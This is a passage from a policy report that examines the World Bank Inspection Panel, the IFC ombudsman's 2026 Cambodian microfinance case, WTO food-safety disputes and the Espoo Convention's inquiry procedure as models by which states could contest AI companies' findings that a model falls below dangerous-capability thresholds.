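Checking that management carries out the plan is also optional. The Panel answers eight yes-or-no questions about the case, such as whether the harm could recur and whether complainants risk retaliation. It recommends a check with a site visit if at least six answers are yes, a check based only on documents if three to five are, and no check if fewer than three are. The board then decides.

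The Panel is also small. It received about 130 requests in its first 25 years and investigated roughly a quarter of them, usually finding that the Bank had broken at least some of its rules. In the 2025 fiscal year it processed eight new requests and registered six, according to the Inspection Panel's *Agility and Resilience During Change*. The Task Force reported that the Panel had ten open cases and a budget of $5.4 million in fiscal 2026. It also found that the Panel receives fewer cases relative to the Bank's portfolio than its counterparts at other development banks, and that its entry conditions are more complicated and restrictive. The low number of cases is therefore weak evidence that the Bank usually follows its rules.

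### Arun III and Singrauli

The first request to the Panel, in October 1994, concerned Arun III, a roughly $1 billion hydroelectric dam that the Bank was considering for a remote valley in Nepal. The Nepali complainants argued that the Bank had not properly studied cheaper alternatives or the effects on people in the valley. The Panel investigated and, in June 1995, reported serious problems with the Bank's compliance. James Wolfensohn, who had become the Bank's president that month, withdrew the Bank's support in August.

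This is the clearest example of a complaint that changed an outcome, though the Panel's report was only one of the causes. Wolfensohn was new and had not staked his reputation on the dam, the Bank had not yet lent the money, and there were doubts about whether Nepal could manage so large a project. But in 2018 an Indian state-owned company began a much larger dam, Arun-3, in the same valley. In the same way, if an AI developer withdrew a model after a complaint, a rival could release a similar one, and the complaint would not bind the rival.

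In 1997 people in Singrauli, a coal-mining region of India, complained to the Panel that a Bank-financed expansion of power plants was driving them from their land without proper compensation. The Panel recommended a full investigation, but India objected and the board authorised only a review of documents in Washington. The Panel still found that the Bank had violated its own policies on resettlement and environmental assessment. Management promised corrective action, but many of the complainants' problems continued for years.

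The Panel could establish a breach in Singrauli without a site visit because the Bank's files contained enough evidence. It was much harder to find out from Washington what was happening to each family or whether the promised remedies reached them. Similarly, a reviewer who had an AI company's records but could not test its model might learn which tests the company skipped, but could not learn what the model would have done in them.

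### Harm compared with having no project

Complainants to the Panel must show both that the Bank broke a rule and that the breach caused or threatens to cause serious harm. The Panel measures that harm against what would have happened without the project. Suppose one of the Kenyan families earned $1,000 a year before the road and $1,100 after it, although the Bank had promised $1,500. If the family would have stayed at $1,000 without the road, the missing $400 does not count as harm. If local incomes were rising anyway and the family would have reached $1,300, the road has cost it $200 a year.

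For a development bank this without-project baseline makes sense, because otherwise it would be liable for every project that did less good than it had hoped. For AI thresholds it could give a badly misleading answer. The harm from a wrong below-threshold finding is the extra risk from going without the stronger safeguards. Suppose a country faces these yearly chances of a disastrous cyberattack:

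- 10% if the company never releases the model
- 9% if it releases the model with ordinary safeguards, because defenders use it to fix flaws
- 5% if it releases the model with the safeguards that the threshold requires

The country is one percentage point safer than it would be with no model, so by that measure it has nothing to complain about. But it is four points worse off than it would be with a correct finding. Although the numbers are invented, the gap would appear whenever a model brought benefits that stronger safeguards would preserve.

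Rival models make the without-project baseline even less suitable. If three companies release models that give an attacker the same help, removing any one of them changes little, so each company could argue that its own model had done no harm. A better test for AI would measure how much risk the correct safeguards would have removed.

The Panel accepts complaints about threatened harm as well as harm that has already happened. An AI procedure would need to keep that rule, because the point of a threshold is to act before a catastrophe.

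### The IFC board's decision of June 2026

The International Finance Corporation (IFC) is the arm of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. Until now it has had its own watchdog, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO). The CAO is in some ways more powerful than the Panel, because it can start investigations itself and recommend remedies. But it still depends on the IFC's board, which consists of the same Executive Directors as the World Bank's.

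In 2022 the ombudsman received a complaint on behalf of 18 Cambodians who had taken out small loans. According to the IFC's *Management Report* (2026), the ombudsman investigated 13 direct and indirect IFC investments in six Cambodian lenders. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026) says that complainants reported losing land and going short of food, and that families reported children leaving school to help repay debts. The ombudsman found that the IFC had failed to assess vulnerable borrowers and social risks properly. Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2026) describes the 142-page investigation report as a detailed account of extensive harm connected with the IFC's breaches.

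On 23 June 2026 the board rejected the central finding. The IFC (2026) announced the decision the next day, saying that there had been "no policy noncompliance" under its sustainability policy. But the board approved a Special Management Action Plan, under which the IFC will hire a local facilitator to help the 18 borrowers seek easier loan terms and will support the creation of a financial ombudsman in Cambodia.

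The board also directed the ombudsman to suspend its other cases on consumer protection in microfinance and take no new ones until the directors had discussed the policy. The CAO's notice (2026) lists ten related cases, nine from Cambodia and one from Rwanda.

The board did not explain in detail in its public statement why there was no breach, but it approved a management report that gives an argument. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's summary, the IFC's managers held that the sustainability policy covered what borrowers did with the money, while separate Client Protection Principles covered how loans were made and repaid. The ombudsman disagreed and held that the existing safeguards applied. The board left the question of whether the policy should cover any part of consumer protection to the policy's next update. The directors also praised the IFC's work in Cambodia, where its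 clients have reached 1.7 million farmers.

Janine Ferretti, the head of the ombudsman's office, resigned the day after the board's statement. In *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti*, Ferretti (2026) wrote that the decision to step down came "in the wake of the Board's decision" and that the resignation would take effect on 1 August. The board thanked Ferretti, and the IFC (2026) said the ombudsman would keep working under its existing mandate.

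Critics attacked both the decision and the way the board made it. The Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board’s Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) called it unprecedented and "a coup" against the accountability system. Both ENDS's *Statement on CAO Cambodia Microfinance*, a joint protest, objected that the board had contradicted the investigation without evidence. Dooley (2026) reported in *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report* that more than 60 nonprofits and experts had warned of a dangerous precedent. By September over 100 had asked the Bank to reverse course, according to *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026), an opinion piece by two campaigners in TriplePundit.

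The Bank Information Center's complaint that the board freed the IFC from any duty to repair the harm seems a little too strong, since the IFC did have to carry out the special plan. But the board granted the plan as an exception, and borrowers in a later case would not be entitled to one. The system also still functions. On 10 July the same board approved an action plan after another ombudsman investigation, into a hydropower project in Pakistan, according to the CAO.

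The directors may have been right about what the sustainability policy covers. The bigger problem is that the IFC's managers argued for a narrow reading of their own rules, and the IFC's board accepted it after an investigation had found against the managers. OpenAI similarly defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by giving its own interpretation of an ambiguous passage in its framework. If a company's directors could respond to a formal review this way, an affected state might lose its complaint even if the investigation confirmed every fact it alleged. An AI procedure would need somebody outside the company to decide what the protocol means, preferably before the investigation begins.

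The Panel has the same weakness. It applies the resolution as it understands it, but the Executive Directors have the authority to interpret the text.

### The merger of the Panel and the ombudsman

On 8 June, two weeks before the Cambodian decision, the boards approved a plan to combine the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and the ombudsman into one Independent Accountability Mechanism. The World Bank (2026) presented it as a way to make complaining simpler, and promised that the new policy would follow a principle of "non-regression", meaning that existing protections should not get weaker. The head of the new mechanism will report directly to the boards and oversee compliance review, mediation and advice.

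The case for a merger is reasonable. The Task Force found that complainants struggle to tell which body to approach, and the Bank increasingly finances projects through its public and private arms together. But the Task Force also found no crisis in any of the three bodies, and the boards approved the merger before anyone had written the policy that would govern it. The Bretton Woods Project reports that the public saw the Task Force's final report only after the vote. Danny Bradlow, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, warned there that the decision left it unclear whether the new compliance unit would be truly independent.

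The boards were still developing the policy in October. On 4 November they appointed Woochong Um, a former senior executive of the Asian Development Bank, to lead the new body. He takes office on 18 January 2027 (Choi 2026, *World Bank taps 2nd Korean vice president*). Until the change takes effect, the Panel and the ombudsman continue under their old rules, except in the suspended microfinance cases. Anyone designing an AI procedure now can copy the Panel's 2025 rules, but the Bank may not keep them.

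### Which mistakes in a below-threshold finding compliance review would catch

A body with the Panel's powers could catch a company that skipped a required test or tested the wrong version of the model. It would also be able to tell from the records whether the company had lowered a model's score or changed the threshold after seeing the results, and whether the right people had approved the finding.

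Compliance with scoring rules would be especially easy to check. Counting refusals as correct answers was enough to put Astra over the threshold on one laboratory test. If another company's protocol required refusals to be counted this way and its staff left them out, a reviewer could find the breach without knowing any biology.

But a company can follow every rule and still reach the wrong conclusion. The outside evaluator Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target. If OpenAI's protocol had required only that test, the company could have followed it and wrongly placed Astra below the Critical threshold. OpenAI's own longer experiments showed that the model was above it. A compliance review would also do little to establish whether four tests of biological design are enough, when a threat might depend on other skills, or whether OpenAI chose the right cutoffs for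 those tests.

Vague rules would also weaken compliance review. OpenAI calls its lines indicative, so a reviewer who followed the Panel's approach might treat them as guidance and find that missing one did not break any rule. Companies would also have a reason to write looser rules if breaking a precise one could lead to an embarrassing investigation. The Bank's staff have a similar incentive, but member states sit on the board that approves the Bank's main policies. AI companies mostly write their own protocols, so compliance review would work much better if a regulator set minimum requirements for them.

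An affected state cannot currently get a reliable account of which tests the company ran, for how long and with what results. A review could provide one even if it found no breach, and the state could then ask scientists whether the evidence in it supports the finding.

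## Contesting the science: WTO disputes over health and food safety measures

Since 1995 governments have argued at the World Trade Organization (WTO) about whether scientific evidence supports official conclusions about risk. An exporting country can complain that another government banned its beef or apples without good scientific reason, and a panel then examines the science behind the ban. An affected state would need this kind of scientific review if a company had followed its testing protocol and still drawn the wrong conclusion. The WTO's rulings explain in unusual detail how closely outsiders should examine a risk assessment. But complainants at the WTO want a product let in, and some of the WTO's tests don't work for a complainant that wants a product held back, as an affected state would.

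### The SPS Agreement

The rules are in the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, known as the SPS Agreement ("phytosanitary" refers to plant health). It covers import bans, quarantines, limits on residues in food and similar measures. These articles matter most for a dispute about science:

| Article | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | A government may restrict trade only as far as necessary to protect life or health, and may not keep a restriction "without sufficient scientific evidence" |
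| 5.1 | It must base the restriction on an assessment of the risks |
| 5.7 | If the evidence is insufficient, it may restrict trade provisionally, but it must look for more evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time |
| 5.8 | If another government thinks a restriction is hurting its exports, it may ask for the reasons and must get an answer, unless the restriction follows an international standard |
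| 11.2 | A panel hearing a scientific dispute should take advice from experts, whom it chooses in consultation with both sides |

Any WTO member government has standing to complain about any other. Kenya has the same right to file as the United States and can do so directly, whereas at the World Bank it would need an Executive Director to act for it.

### From a request for reasons to retaliation

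Japan's dispute with South Korea shows the usual order of events. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Korea banned some Japanese fish and demanded extra tests for radioactive substances in Japanese food.

A government normally begins by asking questions. Article 5.8 requires members to give reasons, and every member must also run an enquiry point, an office that answers questions about its health measures. According to the WTO's 2019 appeal report on the dispute, Korea's office answered Japan's first request incompletely and did not answer the second. The panel found a breach, but the appeal judges held that a single unanswered request was not enough for one. Even so, a right to reasons would greatly help an affected state, which currently cannot make a developer or its home government explain a finding.

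The complaining government can then raise its concern in the SPS Committee, where all WTO members sit. The Committee works by consensus and cannot rule on who is right, but raising a concern there takes little effort, and other governments with the same worry can join in. If an AI procedure had a similar committee, Kenya might learn that Indonesia and Chile had noticed the same gap in a company's tests.

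If talks in the Committee fail, the complaining government requests formal consultations, and after 60 days it can ask for a panel. Japan requested consultations on 21 May 2015, the two governments met that June, and on 28 September the WTO's members agreed to set up a panel, as Third World Network reports. Korea could not have prevented this, because members can refuse a panel only if they all agree to, including the complainant.

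The panel, usually three people with a background in trade, reads the submissions, consults scientists and writes a report. If the complainant wins, the panel recommends that the other government bring its measure into line with the rules. It does not award damages for past losses. Either side may appeal on points of law. If the losing government does nothing after a reasonable period, the complainant may ask for permission to retaliate, normally by raising tariffs on the other government's goods. Arbitrators can limit the retaliation to the value of the trade the complainant is losing.

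Japan's case took almost four years, and Korea kept its restrictions throughout, so delay at the WTO favours the more cautious government. In a dispute over a below-threshold finding, delay would favour the company, because the model would stay in use unless somebody ordered otherwise. Delay might also make the ruling worthless, since companies revise their thresholds often and few frontier models remain at the frontier for close to four years.

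### The beef hormones dispute

North American farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The European Communities, as the EU was then called at the WTO, restricted the practice in 1981 and by 1988 had banned six hormones for this use, along with meat from treated animals. The United States imposed retaliatory tariffs in 1989, before the WTO existed. It lifted them in 1996 and took the dispute to the WTO, where Canada brought a parallel case.

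The same three panellists heard both complaints and ruled against the ban in August 1997. The Europeans appealed to the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing court of appeal, which issued its report, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)*, on 16 January 1998. The judges rejected much of the panel's reasoning but agreed with its main finding that no risk assessment reasonably supported the ban.

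Most of the Europeans' studies on hormone use in cattle concluded that the meat was safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. Other studies found a risk of cancer from the hormones in general, but not from the traces left in meat. The Appellate Body called these studies relevant but not specific enough. An affected state would probably lose for the same reason if it filed general papers on AI and biological weapons without evidence about the particular model.

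One expert, Dr Lucier, told the panel that about 110,000 of every million women in Europe and North America would develop breast cancer, and estimated that one of those cases would come from eating meat from treated cattle. The Appellate Body calculated that this could mean up to 371 people in the EU, which had 371 million inhabitants, though about half that number would have been closer because Lucier's estimate was for women. The Appellate Body gave the estimate little weight because Lucier had not studied the residues in meat.

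The Europeans also worried that farmers would misuse the hormones and that inspectors would miss it. The panel had treated this as a policy question, outside a scientific risk assessment. The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that an assessment should address risk in "human societies as they actually exist", which includes misuse. That ruling would help an affected state, since much of the danger from a frontier model comes from people who deliberately misuse it. But the Europeans lost on this point too, because they had not assessed how likely or serious the misuse was.

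There was almost no evidence on one synthetic hormone, MGA. The United States and Canada had assessed it but declined to share the material, calling it proprietary and confidential. The Europeans objected, but the Appellate Body still held that their ban on MGA lacked a risk assessment. In effect, the Europeans lost because the United States and Canada withheld the data. An AI procedure that copied this approach would let a company defeat a complaint by withholding its test results.

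The Europeans had until 13 May 1999 to comply. They commissioned 17 new studies and kept the ban. The United States asked to retaliate against $202 million of European trade a year, and Canada against C$75 million. On 12 July 1999 arbitrators allowed $116.8 million and C$11.3 million, the amounts they estimated each country was losing in exports. The two countries soon imposed 100% tariffs on selected European goods.

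In 2003 the EU replaced the old ban with a permanent one on the hormone oestradiol-17β and a provisional one on the other five. It argued that it now complied and that the tariffs should end. The United States and Canada disagreed, and the EU brought a case against them. In March 2008 a panel held that the new bans still broke the SPS Agreement, but also that the United States and Canada had broken procedural rules by treating the bans as unlawful without first getting a WTO ruling on them. In October the Appellate Body found serious faults in the panel's work and reversed both conclusions, but it could not decide whether the new ban on oestradiol-17β was lawful, because the facts were too contested. It left the authorisation to retaliate in place.

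The governments eventually negotiated a settlement, and the EU still bans the hormones. In 2009 the EU agreed to let in a quota of duty-free beef from untreated cattle, and the United States phased out its tariffs. Canada reached a similar deal in 2011.

The complainants won the original case and retaliated for about a decade, but the EU accepted the tariffs rather than remove the ban. A frontier developer might also prefer to pay the penalty for a wrong finding if it were small compared with the income from the model.

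### How closely a panel may examine the science

In the 1998 appeal, the Europeans asked for deference, meaning that panels would check whether a government had followed the right procedure and leave its scientific conclusions alone. Under the opposite approach, *de novo* review, a panel could redo the assessment and substitute its own answer. The Appellate Body rejected both and told panels to make an "objective assessment of the facts". It added that panels were poorly suited to redoing the science, but did not explain in much detail what they should do instead.

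It gave a fuller answer a decade later, in the second hormones case. According to the WTO's *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), a panel should not ask whether a risk assessment is correct. It should ask whether the assessment is "supported by coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence". To find out, the panel does the following:

- identifies the science that the government relied on
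- checks that it comes from a qualified and respected source and meets the standards of its field, even if most scientists disagree with it
- checks that the government's conclusions follow from that science
- decides whether the results are strong enough to justify the restriction

The 2008 panel asked six scientists whether oestradiol-17β damages genes, compared their answers and chose the view it found most convincing. It should have started with the EU's own assessment and asked the scientists whether the evidence cited there could support the EU's conclusion. One of them, Dr Guttenplan, told the panel that the EU had thoroughly identified possible harms, but that the evidence that those harms occurred was weak. The panel summarised this testimony without explaining why it did not help the EU.

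The Appellate Body also held that the panel had treated the EU unfairly by relying on two experts, Drs Boisseau and Boobis. Both had worked with an international committee that judged the hormones safe, and the EU's assessment disputed that committee's conclusions, so the panel was in effect asking them to judge a criticism of their own work. The same problem would arise in AI, where many of the people best able to review a company's tests have worked for the company or tested its models under contract.

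Australia's quarantine rules for New Zealand apples produced the next refinement. Australia feared fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees, and a small insect called the apple leafcurling midge. The barriers had lasted a long time, as indicated by the title of the American Society of International Law's account, *Australians Get Their First Taste of New Zealand Apples in Ninety Years*. Australia's risk assessment divided the journey of an infected apple into steps, estimated a probability for each and combined the probabilities. Where evidence was limited, the assessors relied on expert judgment.

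Australia argued that a panel should accept each of the assessors' judgments if it fell within a range that scientists could consider legitimate. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this argument in its 2010 report. A panel should give a government leeway in choosing among respectable studies, but it can examine more strictly how the government reasons from them, including the intermediate steps. Assessors may use expert judgment, but they must record it and explain how they reached it. A panel can also consider several flaws together, even if none would be serious enough individually.

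In this closer review, the panel found that Australia's estimates for four of the eight import steps lacked enough scientific support. Australia had also given events that "would almost certainly not occur" a probability anywhere from zero to one in a million. For one part of the assessment, it treated every value in that range as equally likely, which makes the average one in two million. If the true chance were one in a billion for each apple and Australia imported 100 million apples, it should expect 0.1 such events, but its method would predict 50.

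New Zealand won on the risk assessment. The panel had found all 16 disputed Australian measures inconsistent with WTO rules (University of Reading, 2010). Australia announced the day after the appeal report that it would comply, and New Zealand apples went on sale there in 2011.

An affected state could use the same approach to question OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra was below the Critical biology threshold. OpenAI's evidence would probably pass as respectable science, but its reasoning would be easier to challenge. A reviewer could ask how OpenAI turned expert opinions into cutoffs such as 0.60 and 0.75, and why tests of biological design alone were enough. A compliance review would not answer either question. OpenAI might have good answers, but it would have to provide them in writing.

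A panel does form its own view when a complainant argues under Article 5.6 that a milder measure would protect the importing country just as well. In the apples case, the panel was reluctant to decide this for itself because it feared redoing Australia's assessment. *Australia – Apples* (2010), a post on a trade law blog, reproduces a passage of the ruling that calls this caution "misplaced". The importing government may never have assessed the proposed alternative, so the panel may have to judge whether it would work.

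### Whose level of acceptable risk counts

The SPS Agreement lets each government decide how much risk it will accept. In the 1998 hormones case, Norway gave the example of one country that might want almost no deaths from a substance and another that might accept one death per million people a year. Panels may examine whether a restriction fits the level of risk the government has chosen, but they may not choose a different level.

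The outcome of the Fukushima dispute depended on this rule. Japan proposed that Korea replace its bans and extra tests with a single test for caesium, the main radioactive element that the accident released. Food would pass if it contained less than 100 becquerels of caesium per kilogram. The panel found that under this test, a Korean who ate only Japanese food would receive less radiation from it than Korea's limit of 1 millisievert a year. Japan's worst-case estimate was 0.94 millisieverts. Japanese products supplied only 0.37% of the Korean food market before the accident, so real doses would have been far lower.

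Korea still won on appeal. It had described its level of protection as having three parts: radiation no higher than in the ordinary environment, exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", and a dose below 1 millisievert a year. The panel accepted that description but tested Japan's proposal almost entirely against the 1 millisievert limit. In its April 2019 report, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the panel should have either applied all three parts or explained why some did not count.

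The Appellate Body also overturned the panel's finding of discrimination. SeafoodSource's *WTO Appellate Body upholds Korean restrictions on Japanese food imports* explains that the panel had considered only the contamination in the food, not the conditions in Japan that could contaminate food later. A state contesting an AI finding might similarly argue that a model that scored low in testing could do more once connected to better tools.

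Brewster and Fischer describe Korea's victory as procedural, which seems right. The Appellate Body did not find that Japanese fish was dangerous or change the panel's measurements. A government still cannot defend any restriction it likes by describing its standards vaguely. It must state its level of protection precisely enough for a panel to apply, although the standard can include more than a number.

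Applying this principle to AI would change who decides how much risk is acceptable. At present a company sets one capability threshold for everybody. Under the SPS approach, Kenya could judge the company's safeguards against the level of risk Kenya accepts. This is attractive for one country but hard to extend to all of them. When Korea demands unusually clean fish, Korean shoppers and Japanese fishermen bear most of the cost. But if every country could block a model's release worldwide by applying its own standard, the strictest country would decide for the rest. States would need to agree on a common minimum for release, even if each kept the right to set stricter rules at home.

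### Can a panel separate science from values?

Critics doubt that panels can examine the science without also judging the values behind it. The 1997 hormones panel distinguished "risk assessment", which it regarded as scientific, from "risk management", which it left to politics. The Appellate Body rejected the distinction because the term "risk management" does not appear in the treaty.

The 2008 case shows why the line is hard to draw. The EU assumed that no dose of oestradiol-17β was certain to be harmless, while the United States and Canada assumed that a safe dose existed and that the amount in meat was below it. Dr Cogliano, one of the panel's experts, testified that the evidence had not proved either view. When the evidence can't settle the question, a government's choice of assumption may reasonably depend on whether it would rather lose some trade or risk some cancers. A panel that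 decides which assumption is more scientific may be choosing between lost trade and cancer risk without saying so.

*Of Apples and Oranges (and Hormones in Beef)* argues that the case law gives no strong reason for the way panels now review science, and proposes that the intensity of review should vary with the kind of risk. Checking every intermediate step, as the apples panel did, is also a problem because it comes close to redoing the assessment.

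One reply is that the system already leaves the main value judgment to governments, which set their own level of acceptable risk. Another is that lenient review may be worse. ASIL notes that strict review can become too intrusive, but that lenient review can let protectionism through. Schropp (2012), in *Commentary on the Appellate Body Report in Australia–Apples (DS367)*, describes Australia's assessment as "riddled with scientific uncertainty", but some of its faults had little to do with values. A reviewer can ask where a probability came from without deciding how many diseased trees Australia should tolerate.

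Review can still be useful even though, as critics rightly say, some disputes have no purely scientific answer. A reviewer can require the decision-maker to show where the evidence stops and an assumption begins. OpenAI, for example, describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. How far the model's true ability might exceed that bound is partly a scientific question. An expert panel should say that science cannot settle how large a gap is acceptable to ignore, and leave that decision to whoever has the authority to make it.

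### Attacking a clearance instead of a restriction

In an SPS dispute the complainant argues that a government was too cautious. An affected state would argue that a company was not cautious enough. Some of the WTO's tests work equally well in both directions, but others would protect the wrong party:

| SPS test | What it does for a trade restriction | What happens when the target is a below-threshold finding |
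|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The government must have one that supports its ban | Works: the company must have one that supports its finding |
| Specific evidence | Studies must address the hormone as people eat it | Works: tests must address this model, with the tools its users will have |
| Coherent reasoning | A panel checks each step from evidence to conclusion | Works, if the company discloses the steps |
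| Respectable minority science | A government may rely on it to be careful | Fails: a company could rely on it to be less careful |
| Burden of proof | The exporter must first show that the ban breaks the rules | Fails if the company keeps the evidence |
| Provisional measures | A government may restrict first and investigate further | Must change: the company would have to investigate |
| Less restrictive alternative | The exporter proposes a milder measure | Reversible: the state proposes a stricter one, if there is an agreed level of safety |

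The rule on minority science is the most dangerous one to copy unchanged. Suppose seven of ten qualified biologists conclude that a model has crossed a threshold and three conclude that it has not. If the company relies on the three and reasons coherently from their work, a reviewer applying the 2008 test would uphold its below-threshold finding. The Appellate Body allowed minority views partly because responsible governments may act on them when lives are at stake. That reason supports government caution, but it does not support a company that wants to release a model. For a below-threshold finding, serious disagreement among qualified experts should count against the company, though one eccentric expert should not be able to hold up every release.

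A mistake can also do more harm in an AI review than in a trade dispute. New Zealand growers lose sales if a panel wrongly upholds an apple ban, while a reviewer who wrongly upholds a below-threshold finding could allow an epidemic. Wrongly overturning such a finding delays a useful model or burdens it with safeguards it does not need, but that harm is usually easier to reverse.

The WTO's rule on the burden of proof needs more care when applied to AI threshold findings. The complainant must first produce enough evidence to win if the other side does not answer. The burden then moves to the defending government. In 1997 the hormones panel placed the burden on the European Communities from the start, but the Appellate Body reversed this. The rule is tolerable when the defending government has published its risk assessment, because the complainant can read it and look for mistakes, but a state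 affected by an AI threshold finding usually sees only a summary in a system card.

Two less-discussed articles of the SPS Agreement also offer a better model. Under Article 6.3, a country that claims one of its regions is free of a pest must provide the evidence and give the importing country reasonable access for inspection and testing. Article 4.1 places a similar burden on an exporter that claims its own safety measures work as well as the importer's. If New Zealand declares a valley free of fire blight, it has to show Australia its surveys and let Australian inspectors in, and Australia does not have to find a diseased tree there.

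A below-threshold finding is also a claim that something dangerous is absent, and the party making it again controls the place where others would look for the danger. An AI procedure could therefore put the burden on the company. But New Zealand accepts the burden because it wants to sell apples in Australia, and a company that doesn't need the affected state's market has no such incentive.

Provisional measures would need a similar change. Under Article 5.7, the government that imposes a restriction must also look for the missing evidence. An affected state could not do this, because the company controls the model. OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 shows how the duty might work when it falls on the company. OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber abilities, so it paused some internal work on the model while it ran harder tests. The pause closely resembles a provisional measure,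 except that OpenAI chose it and no other party could have required it.

### Why keeping the model out protects a state less

The SPS Agreement assumes that a government can protect its people by stopping a product at the border. Its definition of a health measure refers to risks within the member's own territory. For example, if Korea turns back a container of fish, the fish cannot harm anyone in Korea, even while the evidence is being disputed.

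A government can also ban an AI model, which may do some good. It can order a company to block local accounts, tell internet providers to block the service, and forbid banks and hospitals from using it. But determined users can disguise their location, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), they can download a copy and run it themselves.

The larger problem is that a model can harm a country without entering it. Suppose 100 people around the world would use a model to attack Kenyan hospitals' computers, and five of them live in Kenya. A perfectly enforced Kenyan ban would stop those five, but the other 95 could still use the model legally where they live and attack over the internet. A pathogen designed with a model's help could likewise arrive with a traveller. The ban might even make Kenya somewhat less safe, if it stopped Kenyan hospitals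 from using the model to find and fix their own security weaknesses.

An affected state needs a say over a model's safeguards or release in other countries, but the SPS Agreement gives no country that power. Korea may block imports of Japanese fish, but it may not stop Japan from selling the fish to Thailand.

Trade retaliation would not work for most non-developer states. The WTO bases the amount of retaliation on the trade a country has lost, and a country exposed to a dangerous model may have lost none. Small countries also do little damage when they raise tariffs on large ones. Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators set its retaliation at $21 million a year. Antigua got permission to retaliate in 2013, but the threat did not make the United States change its law.

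### Appeals that nobody can hear

The WTO's court of appeal, the Appellate Body, no longer functions. It should have seven members and needs three to hear a case. The United States complained that the judges had exceeded their powers and blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 the membership fell below three. The last member's term ended in November 2020, and all seven seats have been empty since.

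Panels still hear cases, but a losing government can stop a panel's report from taking effect by appealing. WTO members cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, and appeals stay pending indefinitely because every seat on the Appellate Body is vacant. Lawyers call this "appealing into the void". Panama did it in January 2025, after a panel ruled against its restrictions on fruit, dairy products and meat from Costa Rica.

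In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Australia, Brazil and others set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members agree to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators and to accept the result. Japan joined in 2023 and the United Kingdom in 2025. In December 2022 the arbitrators decided their first case, a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen chips. The United States has not joined, so it can still block a ruling against it by appealing.

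For AI, the missing member would be the United States, which hosts many of the leading developers. An arrangement among willing states could settle disputes about models from companies in their territory and produce expert opinions on American models that other governments might respect, but it could not bind the United States. Member states would also need a rule that a panel's ruling takes effect unless an appeal succeeds within a fixed time. Otherwise a government could protect a company's finding by appealing and waiting until the company had replaced the model.

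## Contesting a finding of no significant risk: inquiry commissions and objections by other states

Exporters use WTO rules to challenge governments they consider too cautious. Two European procedures let a government complain that someone else was not cautious enough. Under the Espoo Convention, it can ask three experts whether a neighbour's project is likely to do serious harm across the border. Under EU law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), it can object after another member state's authority has judged a new crop safe. Both procedures fit a dispute over a below-threshold finding better than a trade case does, but their records are discouraging. Romania won the first Espoo inquiry, which concerned a Ukrainian canal, but Ukraine dug the canal anyway. EU governments objected to GM crops so routinely that others could learn little about a crop from an objection to it.

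### The Espoo inquiry procedure

Governments adopted the Convention in Espoo, Finland, in 1991, and the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers it. It covers listed projects such as refineries, nuclear power stations, large dams and shipping canals. If a listed project is likely to cause significant harm abroad, the government planning it must notify the neighbours it thinks may suffer, no later than it informs its own public. The neighbours can then comment on the environmental study and discuss ways to reduce the harm.

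These duties depend on the planning government's own opinion about likely harm. If it expects none, it need not notify anyone. Similarly, an AI company avoids the duty to strengthen safeguards if it finds that its model is below the threshold.

Under Article 3(7) of UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), a state that has received no notification from its neighbour can demand enough information to discuss whether significant harm is likely. If the two governments still disagree, either can send that one question to an inquiry commission, and the other cannot refuse.

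Each government appoints one scientific or technical expert, and the two experts choose a president. The president may not be a citizen or resident of either country, work for either government, or have dealt with the matter before. If a government won't appoint its expert, UNECE's Executive Secretary eventually does so. The commission can finish its work even if one side doesn't take part. It has two months to give its opinion and can take up to two more. The whole process should take no more than about ten months, even if one government misses every deadline.

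Both governments must give the commission all relevant documents, facilities and information, and help it to call witnesses. They normally split its expenses equally. Other states with a factual interest can take part if the commission agrees. The commission's opinion must follow accepted scientific principles and include any dissenting view.

The commission answers the scientific question itself, whereas a WTO panel checks only whether someone else's assessment rests on coherent reasoning and respectable science. The commission's own judgment is easier to defend than a panel's would be because its members are scientists or engineers rather than trade specialists.

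If the answer is yes, the government planning the project must notify its neighbour, share the environmental study, hold consultations and take the results into account. It may then go ahead even if the neighbour still objects.

### The Bystroe Canal

In May 2004 Ukraine began dredging the Bystroe, a branch of the Danube in the Ukrainian part of the delta. It wanted a route to the Black Sea that did not pass through Romania, where most of the delta lies. The delta is a protected wetland, and Romania feared for its wildlife and its economy.

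Ukraine wrote to Romania about the project in 2002 but sent its environmental study only in August 2004, four months after approving the first phase. Ukraine explained that it saw no need to follow the Convention in detail because it did not think significant cross-border harm was likely, according to UNECE's *Report of the Meeting of the Parties to the Convention* (2008). According to a US embassy cable published by Scoop, Ukraine also considered the Convention irrelevant to work on its own territory.

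Romania complained in May 2004 to the Convention's Implementation Committee, which reviews whether states follow the rules. On 19 August, Romania also asked for an inquiry. The Committee then had to set the complaint aside because it may not examine a matter that is before an inquiry commission.

The inquiry soon stalled for lack of money. UNECE's *Report of the Eighth Meeting* (2005) records that by April 2005 Ukraine had not paid its share. Romania asked the commission to proceed on the Romanian contribution alone, but the secretariat doubted that this was practical. Ukraine said its payment should arrive by the end of May.

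The commission reported on 10 July 2006, almost 23 months after Romania's request. All three experts, including the one Ukraine had appointed, concluded that significant cross-border harm was likely. They expected the project to destroy floodplains where fish spawn and birds nest. Sediment would affect fish downstream, and dumping dredged material at sea would make the water muddier. The second phase could do more damage in some respects.

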